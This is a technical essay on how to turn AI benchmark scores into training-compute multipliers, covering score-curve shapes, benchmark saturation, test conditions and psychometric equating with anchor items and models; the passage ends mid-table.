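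The derivation is idealized, since a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes doesn't need every token to be right. Differences in question difficulty can also produce an S-shape. If ability rises steadily with log compute, item response theory gives each question its own logistic curve, and the benchmark score is the average of those curves, so a wider mix of easy and hard questions makes the rise longer and flatter.

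A logistic curve is symmetric and steepest at 50%, while a Gompertz curve is steepest at 37%. The difference is hard to see in the middle of the scale but matters at the ends. The table compares a logistic and a Gompertz curve that agree exactly at 30% and 70%.

| Rise in score | Extra compute, logistic | Extra compute, Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 3% to 30% | 57x | 10x |
| 30% to 70% | 13x | 13x |
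| 70% to 97% | 57x | 193x |

If the reference models score 30% and 70% and the technique scores 97%, choosing the Gompertz curve would make the analyst's reported N more than three times larger.

The best evidence for the Gompertz form comes from Krajewski and colleagues, who trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 2.0% of the score. The common two-step approach, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, had an error of 6.4% when the second step was logistic. This is good evidence for predicting accuracy directly, but it doesn't settle whether Gompertz beats a plain logistic curve in log compute, because they didn't report that comparison.

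Data from published models often can't settle it either. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted both shapes to the best score achieved by each date, so its curves show scores against time and aren't reference curves. On GPQA Diamond, a logistic curve fitted best, with a ceiling of 92%. On HumanEval, a programming test with ten data points, a Gompertz curve fitted best by a narrow margin, but its ceiling was an impossible 104%. A fitted ceiling can easily be wrong by more than the two points in the example above.

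### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks. For each one, it divided the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error to get R, then calculated a saturation index, exp(−R²). An index near 1 means the gap is much smaller than the expected noise. The index was at least 0.7 (high or very high saturation) for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was at least 0.9 (very high).

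I would not rely on the exact count of saturated benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in the standard error with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't look unsaturated just because of their size. A 500-question test is then treated as if it had about 22 questions. If its top five models range from 92% to 97%, the saturation index is 0.58, which they call moderate saturation. With all 500 questions counted, the index is nearly zero. They sort benchmarks into five saturation bands, and only 18% of those in their data stayed in the same band after this change. The order from most to least saturated was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

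Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age stood out in a regression that included the other properties. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index is calculated using the number of questions.

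Akhtar and colleagues found no reliable benefit from open-ended answers or from keeping the test questions private. Only four of the benchmarks were private, so the evidence about secrecy is weak. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

The index also counts benchmarks where the top models are tied at, say, 40%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Such a tie may not matter for a compute claim, because five developers with similar budgets can be tied while the reference curve is still steep, in which case the benchmark can still measure N.

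### Fitting the floor and ceiling from data

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated both the floor and the ceiling from the data. They fitted a logistic curve in log compute to the scores of thousands of open models from a public leaderboard. The curve follows the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, because they wanted to know what developers can reliably achieve after further training. The highest score is too easily distorted. For example, one model built on a 1-billion-parameter base scored 83% on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%.

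Each curve was fitted to one period's models and checked against the next period's. If a curve remains accurate, about 98% of the new models should fall below it. On average, the logistic curve missed this target by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the error stayed within 2 points in every period. The curve moved upward on the hardest MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Zhang and colleagues used a related model, based on size and release date, to estimate that the attainable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest releases in their data, and the attainable MMLU-Pro score from 15% to 52%.

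A reference curve needs a date, because comparing a 2026 technique with a MATH curve from early 2024 includes two years of other people's improvements in N. A curve that passes Zhang and colleagues' test may still give unstable compute estimates. The test counts how many models lie above the curve, and where the curve is nearly flat, a shift too small to alter that count can change the implied compute a lot.

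On an older version of the leaderboard, all six benchmarks had saturated by the third of four periods. More compute then brought little or no improvement on any of them except MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, so the other five were useless for estimating N.

### Harder questions and retired tests

The simplest remedy for a score near the ceiling is a harder test. Moving a model from 97% to 50% on 500 questions cuts one standard error from a factor of 1.5 in compute to 1.15, assuming the curve has the same shape. Zhou and colleagues analyzed 12 models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 questions and found too few hard questions. Even the harder benchmarks had many that were only moderately difficult for the best models. When they selected questions using their estimates of difficulty and other properties, the tests separated the top models better and agreed more closely with human preferences.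 Twelve models are very few for estimating four properties of every question, so the estimates for individual questions are probably rough.

A harder test also needs its own reference curve or a link to the old test, so dropping a saturated benchmark takes less work than replacing it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, notes that such a benchmark may still work as a coarse filter. It can show that a model is far better than one scoring 50%, but not how much better. Analysts should decide what to drop before they see the technique's results, for instance by setting a maximum standard error in log compute. Otherwise they may keep the benchmarks that happen to give a large N.

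Dropping individual models can also introduce bias. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy. But this filter keeps weak models that guessed luckily and drops equally weak ones that didn't, which raises the lower end of the curve. The effect is small on tests with many questions, where luck rarely adds 5 points.

Choosing reference models from across the whole curve helps when the testing budget is limited. Zhang and colleagues started with the largest and smallest models and a couple near the steepest point, then added whichever models most reduced the curve's expected error per unit of budget. They recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the testing budget.

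### Giving weak models hints

Small models often score near zero on hard tests, so their scores barely constrain a fitted curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a forecast based on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family put a larger one at nearly 100%, when it scored 12%.

To address this, they made the test easier by controlled amounts, putting part of a worked solution in the prompt, either the beginning or the whole text with random words hidden. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help acted much like extra compute. They fitted one S-shaped surface to accuracy across help and compute, then set the help to zero to predict how larger models would do on the original test. For the Qwen2.5 model, the prediction error fell from 88 points to 3. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median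 error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

Whether 4.3 points is good enough depends on the slope of the curve. On our example curve, 4.3 points corresponds to a factor of 1.3 in compute at a score of 50%, but nearly 10 at 3% or 97%. The method also needs worked solutions that the models can use. In one family, models trained with less than 10²² FLOP got at most 12% of grade-school maths problems right even when given the full solution.

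Developers can also get a signal from weak models by measuring the probability they give to the right answer instead of their accuracy, or by letting them try each problem many times. But the probability isn't the score developers care about, and repeated attempts can take a lot of compute.

### Estimating ability from transcripts

Two models may solve the same problem in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether those differences reveal ability when scores no longer do. The researchers, from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organizations, simulated saturation using past models, counting a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They then tried to predict 16 newer models' ability on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts of correct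 answers to the saturated ones.

The best method used a language model to compare two transcripts at a time and judge which suggested greater ability. Its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. This baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones, and a baseline that accounted for this trend would probably have done better. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, but not in science or maths.

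The method failed on the first reasoning models of early 2025. It underestimated their maths ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale when comparing them with older models. If one unit equals one logit on our example curve, that would understate the compute multiplier by a factor of 25 to 100. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the squared error by only about half. This is a serious problem for compute claims because people want to know the multiplier for techniques like reasoning training.

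## Deciding whether two benchmarks can be equated

How far an analyst can trust a conversion from a new benchmark's scores to an old reference curve depends on how alike the two benchmarks are. Moses lists six requirements that a conversion has to meet to count as equating. The table applies them to language models. (A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps.)

| Requirement | Meaning for language models | Evidence | Typical failure |
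|---|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both benchmarks test the same abilities in the same proportions | A common specification; near-perfect correlation after allowing for chance errors | The new edition has more law questions and fewer chemistry questions |
| Same conditions of measurement | Same prompt, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and judge | Models score the same when evaluators rerun them under the other benchmark's settings | Evaluators give the newer models a better scaffold |
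| Equal and high reliability | Chance affects both scores equally, and only a little | Repeated runs and different halves of the questions rank the models alike | The old test has 500 questions and the new one has 30 |
| Equity | Developers have no reason to prefer one benchmark | At each level of ability, converted scores have the same distribution as scores on the old test | The successor has ten answer options instead of four, which leaves less room for lucky guesses |
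| Population invariance | The link is the same whichever models analysts use to estimate it | Separate links for different groups of models agree | A link based on ordinary models gives reasoning models the wrong scores |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score | The formula itself | The analyst uses a regression |

### The same abilities in the same proportions

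Two tests of general knowledge can weight subjects very differently. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that the knowledge test MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so a simple average gives law nearly six times the weight. Suppose a technique raises chemistry scores by 20 points and does nothing for law. The combined score on those two subjects would rise by 2.9 points, but it would rise by 10 on a version with equal numbers of questions in each. A link based on models without the technique can't correct for this, because the technique changes how scores on the two versions relate.

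Even benchmarks in unrelated subjects can correlate strongly, because large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, so a strong correlation is limited evidence that two benchmarks measure the same construct. Factor analysis, which looks for the smallest set of abilities that explains the pattern of scores, is more informative. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes one such analysis, which traced performance on 27 tasks to three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. If two benchmarks depend on these factors in different proportions, they don't measure the same construct.

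### Why equal conditions are hard to secure

Exam boards control how long candidates have, what they may bring and how examiners mark the papers. For a language model, the test conditions include the token budget, which limits how much text the model can process and write.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, ten times the usual budget added 11.7 points, though on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the gain was 0.3 points, but evaluators already allow up to about 16 million tokens on that benchmark.

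Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a gain of 11.9 points would look like a compute multiplier of about 10, even though the training hasn't changed. Some of the gain came from generous rules, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, and in half of the runs the model was told whether each answer was correct. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points, which could still be mistaken for a multiplier of about 5.

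If a change in conditions affected all models in the same way, an analyst could link the scores by running some models under both sets of conditions and adjusting for the difference. But the gains varied widely from model to model, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets.

Sometimes even the order of the models changes. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, with a limit of 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62.4% and GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 94.9% and LLaMA no more than 91.7%. No conversion between scores at these two limits can fit both models, because a higher score at one limit has to convert to a higher score at the other.

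These token limits are tiny by current standards. Part of the effect is due to truncation, because an answer counted as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before finishing it. Qwen-3 32B ran out on 59.7% of GPQA Diamond questions even at the highest limit. Some of the other reversals were too small to distinguish from chance.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets, but it isn't obvious what to match. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models on a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed, so equal limits did not mean equal amounts of reasoning. Effort settings also differ between developers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's settings stop at "high", while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have a further level. The three models kept the same order when all of them ran at "high", so the mismatch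 was harmless in that case.

Scaffolds cause a similar problem. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median range of 15.6 points between scaffolds running the same model on the leaderboard of SWE-bench, an older coding benchmark. Some of that range is noise, since repeat entries with the same model and scaffold had a median range of 5.4 points.

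A larger benchmark doesn't solve this. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that wording, sampling settings and context shift a model's scores systematically, whereas the usual error formulas assume random mistakes that average out.

A change of judge is easier to deal with. Many open-ended benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and replacing that model is like hiring stricter or more lenient examiners. Moses describes a remedy called trend scoring, in which the new examiners re-mark some of the old papers and the testers adjust for the difference. People evaluating AI can do the same if they have kept the old answers. If the prompts, scaffolds or budgets differ, they have to rerun some reference models under the same conditions as the technique's model.

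### Reliability and the equity requirement

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers rather than chance. It depends on the models tested as well as the questions. Suppose models average 60% on a 500-question benchmark and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance adds a standard error of 2.2 points, so the reliability is 10²/(10² + 2.2²), or 0.95. Now suppose newer models cluster around 97% and their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error is 0.76 points, and the reliability falls to 0.30. An analyst therefore can't equate a saturated benchmark with its successor using only the models that saturated it.

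Adding questions helps only with the luck of which questions come up. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking particular combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models, because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. With infinitely many tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would be

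V / (V + W/k)

where V is the variance between models, W is the variance from how well models and scaffolds suit each other, and k is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal and the evaluators use two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67. In the benchmarks studied, unlimited tasks would have added at most about 0.10. A claim about a training technique is a claim about the model, so the lower range is the relevant one.

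Equity is the strictest of the six requirements. Let X be the new test, Y the old one, and e the function that converts X scores to the Y scale. Equity requires that

P(e(X) ≤ y | θ) = P(Y ≤ y | θ) for every score y and every ability θ

Test takers of any given ability must have the same chance of reaching any given score whichever test they take. Suppose two benchmarks are equally hard but one has 100 questions and the other 1,000, and a model gets 70% right in the long run. Its chance of scoring at least 75% is about 16% on the short benchmark and less than one in a thousand on the long one. The benchmarks satisfy what psychometricians call first-order equity, because the model's average score is the same on both, but not second-order equity, which also requires equal variance.

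Lord proved in 1980 that exact equity is possible only if both tests are perfectly reliable or are already strictly parallel, meaning indistinguishable. *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating* (Brennan, 2010) recounts that people sometimes summarize this by calling equating "either impossible or unnecessary". Exact equity is otherwise impossible because a conversion only relabels scores, and it does so in the same way for everyone. It can make a hard test look easier, but it can't remove the extra luck in a short test at every level of ability.

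*Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited* (van der Linden, 2019) showed that Lord's proof relies on an incorrect statistical assumption, although the theorem still holds because test scores are discrete. Relaxing the problem gives the opposite result, that any two tests of the same ability can be equated, whatever their reliability or length. Van der Linden has also proposed a separate conversion for each ability level. Moses advises against reporting scores this way, because two test takers with the same score on the same test could receive different converted scores. For compute claims, this method would also be circular, because choosing a conversion requires knowing the model's ability, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

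The usual reply to Lord is that the requirements are aims. Moses calls them "aspirational", and Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) describes equity as a tenet rather than a requirement. Brennan's calculations support this view. In an example with two tests of slightly different difficulty, one equating method missed first-order equity by an average of 0.30 percentage points with 20 questions and 0.10 with 60. Many AI benchmarks have hundreds of questions, so differences in conditions or content are likely to matter far more than this error.

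Meeting a requirement exactly can be silly. Brennan mentions that testers could make two tests equally reliable by adding random noise to the better one, and dismisses the idea. For compute claims, it makes sense to judge whether a conversion is good enough by expressing the mismatch in compute. A mismatch worth a factor of 1.2 hardly matters to a claimed multiplier of 10, but it could account for most of a claimed 1.3.

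### Equating, concordance and prediction

Tests that differ in content can still be linked by a concordance, which matches scores by percentile. The 80th-percentile score on one test, for example, corresponds to the 80th-percentile score on the other. American colleges use a concordance between two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. It differs for men and women, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT total and a quarter of the ACT total in the version that Moses discusses. A concordance therefore depends on the mix of test takers used to produce it.

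Equating and concordance can use the same formula. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each test's scores in the same group, the simplest version is

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Prediction asks what score a test taker would probably get on the other test. The best linear prediction includes the correlation ρ between the tests:

y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Unless the two tests' scores are perfectly correlated, regression pulls predicted scores towards the average, because an unusually high score partly reflects luck or a strength peculiar to one test. This happens whether we predict Y from X or X from Y, so the regression of Y on X is not the inverse of the regression of X on Y.

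Suppose the models that took both benchmarks average 40% on the new one (X), with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 60% on the old one (Y), with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.8. If a model scores 70% on the new benchmark, the regression of Y on X predicts 60 + 0.8 × (10/15) × 30, or 76%, on the old one. Starting from 76%, the regression of X on Y predicts 40 + 0.8 × (15/10) × 16, or 59.2%, on the new one, almost 11 points below the original score. Linear equating, which leaves out the correlation, converts 70% to 80% and 80% back to 70%.

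This can bias a compute multiplier in either direction. Say the 70% belongs to a model with a new technique, and the reference curve is on the old benchmark. There are three ways to find the matching score on that curve:

| Method | Matching score on the old benchmark |
|---|---|
| Predict the technique's old score from its new one | 76% |
| Align the two scales | 80% |
| Predict the reference models' new scores and find where they reach 70% | 85% |

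On the reference curve from the earlier score-error example, going from 76% to 85% takes about 2.4 times as much compute. Two analysts with the same data could therefore report multipliers that differ by a factor of about 2.4, just because they ran the regression in opposite directions.

Prediction is the right way to estimate how a model would have scored on a test it never took. The estimate should include its error, which here has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 6 points. The 95% range around a prediction of 76% runs from about 64% to 88%, which covers more than a factor of eight in compute. Predictions also work best for test takers like those in the original sample, and a model trained with a new technique may differ from them in how its scores on the two tests are related.

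### Four common cases

**A refreshed question set with the same specification** is the best candidate for equating. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), for example, reports results on both the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions under the same token limits. If the two sets meet the requirements closely enough, an analyst can convert a 2026 score to the 2025 scale, read the multiplier off the 2025 curve, and include the linking error in its uncertainty. But each year has only 30 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Newer models may also have trained on the 2025 problems, in which case their 2025 scores partly measure memory.

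**A corrected edition.** If evaluators have kept the models' answers, they can rescore them with the corrected answer key and leave out the deleted questions, so they don't need a link. Otherwise, linking the two editions can fairly be called "equating" in the middle of the scale if the corrections are few and the conditions haven't changed. In the earlier example with 10 faulty questions out of 500, dropping them turns a score of 50% into 51%, which hardly affects a compute claim. Dropping them also turns 97% into 99%, and that close to the top of the scale, a small error in the link can change the multiplier a lot.

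Corrected editions of a benchmark often change the testing rules too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a cleaned-up benchmark of 642 coding tasks with a fixed testing protocol. Scores from other protocols don't meet the requirement of equal conditions, so they provide only a weaker link until someone reruns the older models. The scaffold may matter less under a fixed protocol. When the benchmark's developers ran three open models in three scaffolds, the main difference was how many tokens the models used.

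**A harder successor.** Linking a benchmark to a harder successor is similar to linking school tests for different ages, which psychometricians call vertical scaling. The tests cover similar material but differ in difficulty, and their scores are not interchangeable. Children improve most on whatever their grade is being taught, so the link can depend on which grade the testers study. The link between benchmarks could likewise depend on which models are studied, if developers train some models heavily on the kind of question that the successor emphasizes. The successor may also have a different format. For example, MMLU-Pro has up to ten answer options, while MMLU has four.

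Such a link can support an approximate multiplier if the analyst names the models used to estimate the link. The link should cover only the range where both benchmarks separate models. If the model that uses the technique scores higher than every model used to estimate the link, it is safer to claim only a lower bound on the multiplier.

Two benchmarks in different subjects, such as chemistry and law, can't be equated, even if their scores correlate strongly. An analyst can use one score to predict the other, for example by saying that models with a certain chemistry score usually get about 60% in law. They can also align the two score distributions to show whether a model ranks higher in chemistry or in law. Neither method lets the analyst substitute a chemistry score for a law score in a compute claim, because a technique may improve one and leave the other unchanged. The analyst should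 use a separate reference curve for each subject and report two multipliers.

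## Choosing anchor items and anchor models

Linking two benchmarks requires data that separate test difficulty from model ability. Psychometricians designed their standard methods of collecting such data for people, who get tired and remember questions but take exams by the thousands. Language models can answer each question without fatigue or memory of earlier ones, but there are far fewer of them, many are closely related, and developers withdraw the old ones.

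### Which models take which test

The table lists the main designs that Moses describes, with their prospects for language models.

| Design | Who takes what | Main assumption | Feasible for models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single group | Everyone takes both tests | Taking one test doesn't affect the other | Yes, for models that evaluators can still run |
| Counterbalanced | Everyone takes both tests, half in each order | Comparing the halves reveals any order effect | Yes, but usually unnecessary |
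| Randomly equivalent groups | Random halves of one group take one test each | The halves are equally able | Rarely, because there are too few models |
| Non-equivalent groups with an anchor test (NEAT) | Two different groups take one test each, and both take the anchor questions | The anchor relates to each test in the same way in both groups | Yes, if the old models' answers to the anchor questions survive |

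The single-group design is the natural first choice. Fatigue and practice don't affect a model that answers each question in a new session, so the order of the tests doesn't matter. Evaluators need a fixed version of the model, because a provider may update the system behind a product name between the two tests. With both scores for every model, evaluators can also measure how strongly the benchmarks correlate, which helps to check that they measure the same thing reliably.

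The weak point is the sample of anchor models. An exam board can treat a few thousand candidates as representative of everyone who will sit the exam, but nobody can draw models at random from a population, and the available ones come from a limited number of developers. A link may therefore fit these models closely and still be wrong for a model trained with a new technique.

Splitting the models at random between the benchmarks is a poor substitute for running every model on both. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on each benchmark and a correlation of 0.95. If the same 20 models are run on both, the estimated difference in difficulty has a standard error of 0.7 points. With two random groups of 20, the standard error is 3.2 points, because one group may contain better models. Reducing it to 0.7 points would take 400 models in each group.

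Benchmark makers can instead assign questions to editions at random, as the makers of the Army Alpha did. Someone who writes 1,000 questions can publish a random half and keep the other half for the next edition. If the share of models that answer a question correctly has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across questions, the two halves will typically differ in average difficulty by about 1.6 points. This works only if the maker plans for the next edition from the start.

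NEAT is useful when the old models can no longer take the new benchmark and the new models have saturated the old one. For example, suppose the two groups have these averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Group | Old benchmark | Anchor questions | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old models | 60% (15) | 50% (12) | Not taken |
| New models | Not taken | 70% (8) | 50% (10) |

A new model scores 40% on the new benchmark, one standard deviation below its group's average. The matching score on the anchor items, also one standard deviation below that group's average, is 62%. Among the old models, 62% on the anchor items is one standard deviation above average, which matches 75% on the old benchmark. This method, called chaining, assumes that each conversion would be the same in the other group.

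The main alternative to chaining, poststratification, uses anchor scores to predict how a group would have done on the test it didn't take. If the anchor and the old benchmark correlate at 0.9, poststratification puts the average new model at 82.5% on the old benchmark, while chaining puts it at 85%. On our example curve, the difference is a factor of 1.3 in compute. According to Moses, poststratification has less error when the groups are similar, and chaining has less when they are far apart. Generations of models are usually far apart, so chaining is the safer default.

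### What can go wrong with shared questions

Shared questions work as anchors only if they are as hard for the new models as for old models of equal ability. Questions that leak into the new models' training data break this assumption. Suppose the new models would get 60 of 100 anchor questions right without leaks, but 10 of the questions leaked. If the models get all 10 of those right and 60% of the rest, their score rises to 64%. An analyst who attributes the extra four points to ability will conclude that the new benchmark is harder than it is, and will convert its scores to old scores that are too high. On our example curve, this inflates the multiplier by a factor of about 1.3.

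Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for leaked test questions by comparing accuracy on original questions with accuracy on paraphrases. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Under the main training settings, these models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the gap found in clean base models. Two control models trained only on the legitimate data showed no such advantage.

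Among 47 public models, rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997. Xiao and Cheng conclude that leakage mostly raises every model's score by a similar amount. That is less of a problem for a leaderboard than for a link between generations, where the old models may predate the leak and a boost shared by all the new models would look like greater ability.

Clean models for comparison are scarce. In the 12-model data set from Zhou and colleagues, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model whose training data clearly predated the benchmark. Paraphrasing can also change how hard a question is. Clean base models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The audit flagged 215 questions as suspect anchors, but most were flagged because their paraphrases were harder, not because the questions had leaked. The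 audit also missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, though newly written questions revealed them.

An anchor's difficulty can change even if the anchor hasn't leaked, for instance if judges become stricter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of unchanged models. Voters' preferences between the two answers showed no trend in 2024. So the meaning of a "both bad" vote changed between 2023 and 2024, unlike the meaning of a preference for one answer over the other.

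Unchanged models can be used to correct for this drift. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift in strictness from votes on other models, then subtracted it from the scores of the model they were studying. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

AI judges can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of items with human scores and having the current judge re-score them at regular intervals. Neither the items nor the human scores change, so any systematic shift comes from the judge.

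### What can go wrong with shared models

A model with fixed weights is a more stable anchor than a question because it can't learn leaked answers between one test and the next, though it may have seen one benchmark during training and not the other. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used shared models to analyze large benchmarks in pieces. It split each benchmark into sets of at least 100 questions and estimated the properties of each set separately. The same models had answered every set, so it could use the models' abilities to put all the sets on one scale.

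Anchor models can become unavailable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 205 models that had disappeared from Chatbot Arena's leaderboard without notice, although the site had officially marked only 47 as deprecated. A model missing from a leaderboard may still be available elsewhere, but once a company shuts off access to a closed model, outsiders can't run it on a new benchmark. Open-weight models avoid this problem because evaluators can store their own copies.

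Ten models from one family also provide less evidence than ten from different developers, because they are likely to share strengths and weaknesses. Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of science questions. When they estimated the questions' properties without any Mixtral models, the error in predicting those models' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a random split. The error was also 4.4 points when they used models released before May 2024 to predict later ones. But the error in estimated ability was about 50% higher than in the random split when they split by release date, and only 8% higher when they left out Mixtral. The age of the anchor models may therefore matter more than their family, although this evidence comes from one benchmark and one family.

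Very strong and very weak models make poor anchors. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tried 22 anchors on a benchmark that compares every model with a single anchor model, and found that a poor choice sharply reduced agreement with human rankings. If an anchor beats or loses to every other model, the results can't show which of those models is better. Linking uses anchor models differently, but a model that scores 98% on the old benchmark also gives little information about how the two scales relate.

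The same applies to questions. Li and colleagues removed questions that models answered correctly more than 95% of the time on average. For a link, it is better to check the newest models separately, because a question that weak models often miss can have a moderate average even if every new model gets it right.

### Extending a scale with fixed anchors

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, use a method from school testing called fixed-parameter calibration to add new benchmarks to an existing scale. Their item response model allows for several abilities at once:

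P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·θ + d)))

Here θ is a list of the model's abilities, a is a list of the question's discriminations (one for each ability), and d is higher for easier questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. A set of reference models answers the first dataset, and the analyst estimates a and d for every question.
2. The analyst sorts the questions into clusters with similar properties and keeps the most representative question from each cluster as an anchor.
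3. When a new dataset arrives, the analyst uses the reference models' answers to estimate its questions' properties, while holding those of the existing anchors fixed. The new dataset then gets its own anchors.
4. A new model answers only the anchors. The analyst finds the abilities that make its answers most likely, then predicts its accuracy on the full datasets.

A simplified case with one ability and a discrimination of 1 shows how this carries the scale forward. Suppose the old anchors have a fixed difficulty of 0, so models that get half of them right have an ability of 0. If those models answer a new question correctly 27% of the time, its difficulty must be 1. A later model that gets 73% of the old anchors right has an ability of 1, so it should have a 50% chance of answering the new question correctly.

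The usual alternative, concurrent calibration, re-estimates all parameters whenever a dataset is added. This takes more computation as the collection grows, and it shifts the scale, so old ability estimates can't be compared directly with new ones.

Habba and colleagues tested their method on two collections. One had 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The other had 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. They added the datasets one at a time in random order and predicted each test model's accuracy on the newest dataset. With 100 anchors per dataset, the average error was 2 to 3 percentage points, and it didn't increase as they added more datasets. Concurrent calibration was about as accurate.

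Errors were substantially larger when the researchers replaced the clustered anchors with the most discriminating questions. The clustered anchors covered a wide range of difficulty and discrimination, while the most discriminating questions covered only a narrow part of the range.

Bunched anchors are especially risky when linking generations of models. Suppose they fix the zero of the scale correctly but leave a 10% error in its unit. Models near the anchors are barely affected, but a model three logits away is off by 0.3 logits, which is a factor of 1.6 in compute on our example curve. Moses reports that exam anchors should match the test's average difficulty but needn't have the same spread. That advice is reasonable when candidates from two years have similar ability, but less so for models several generations apart.

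The method also needs many reference models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, errors were unstable with 25 models and stabilized only at around 100, though 25 were enough on MMLU. Twenty-five models can be too few partly because they give only 25 right-or-wrong answers to each question, so even the share of correct answers has a standard error of 10 percentage points when the true share is 50%. A developer with five reference models could use them to link total scores, but probably not to estimate the properties of individual questions.

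### Predicting similar models is easier than linking generations

Habba and colleagues got their error of 2 to 3 points, which seems small enough for many compute claims, on an easier task than linking an old benchmark to its successor. Their test models answered 100 questions from the same dataset whose score the method was predicting, and a simple average over 100 random questions is already a fair estimate of that score. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with fixed-parameter calibration and 0.91 with random questions. Both reached 0.98 on MMLU, but some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions, so for those subjects the sample was the whole test.

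The reference models and the test models also came from the same collection. The idea of using about 100 anchors per benchmark goes back to *tinyBenchmarks*, which reported an average error of around 2%. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods of this general kind on 19 benchmarks. In one test they split the models at random. In the other they learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the top 30%. With 100 questions per model, the average errors in percentage points were:

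| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
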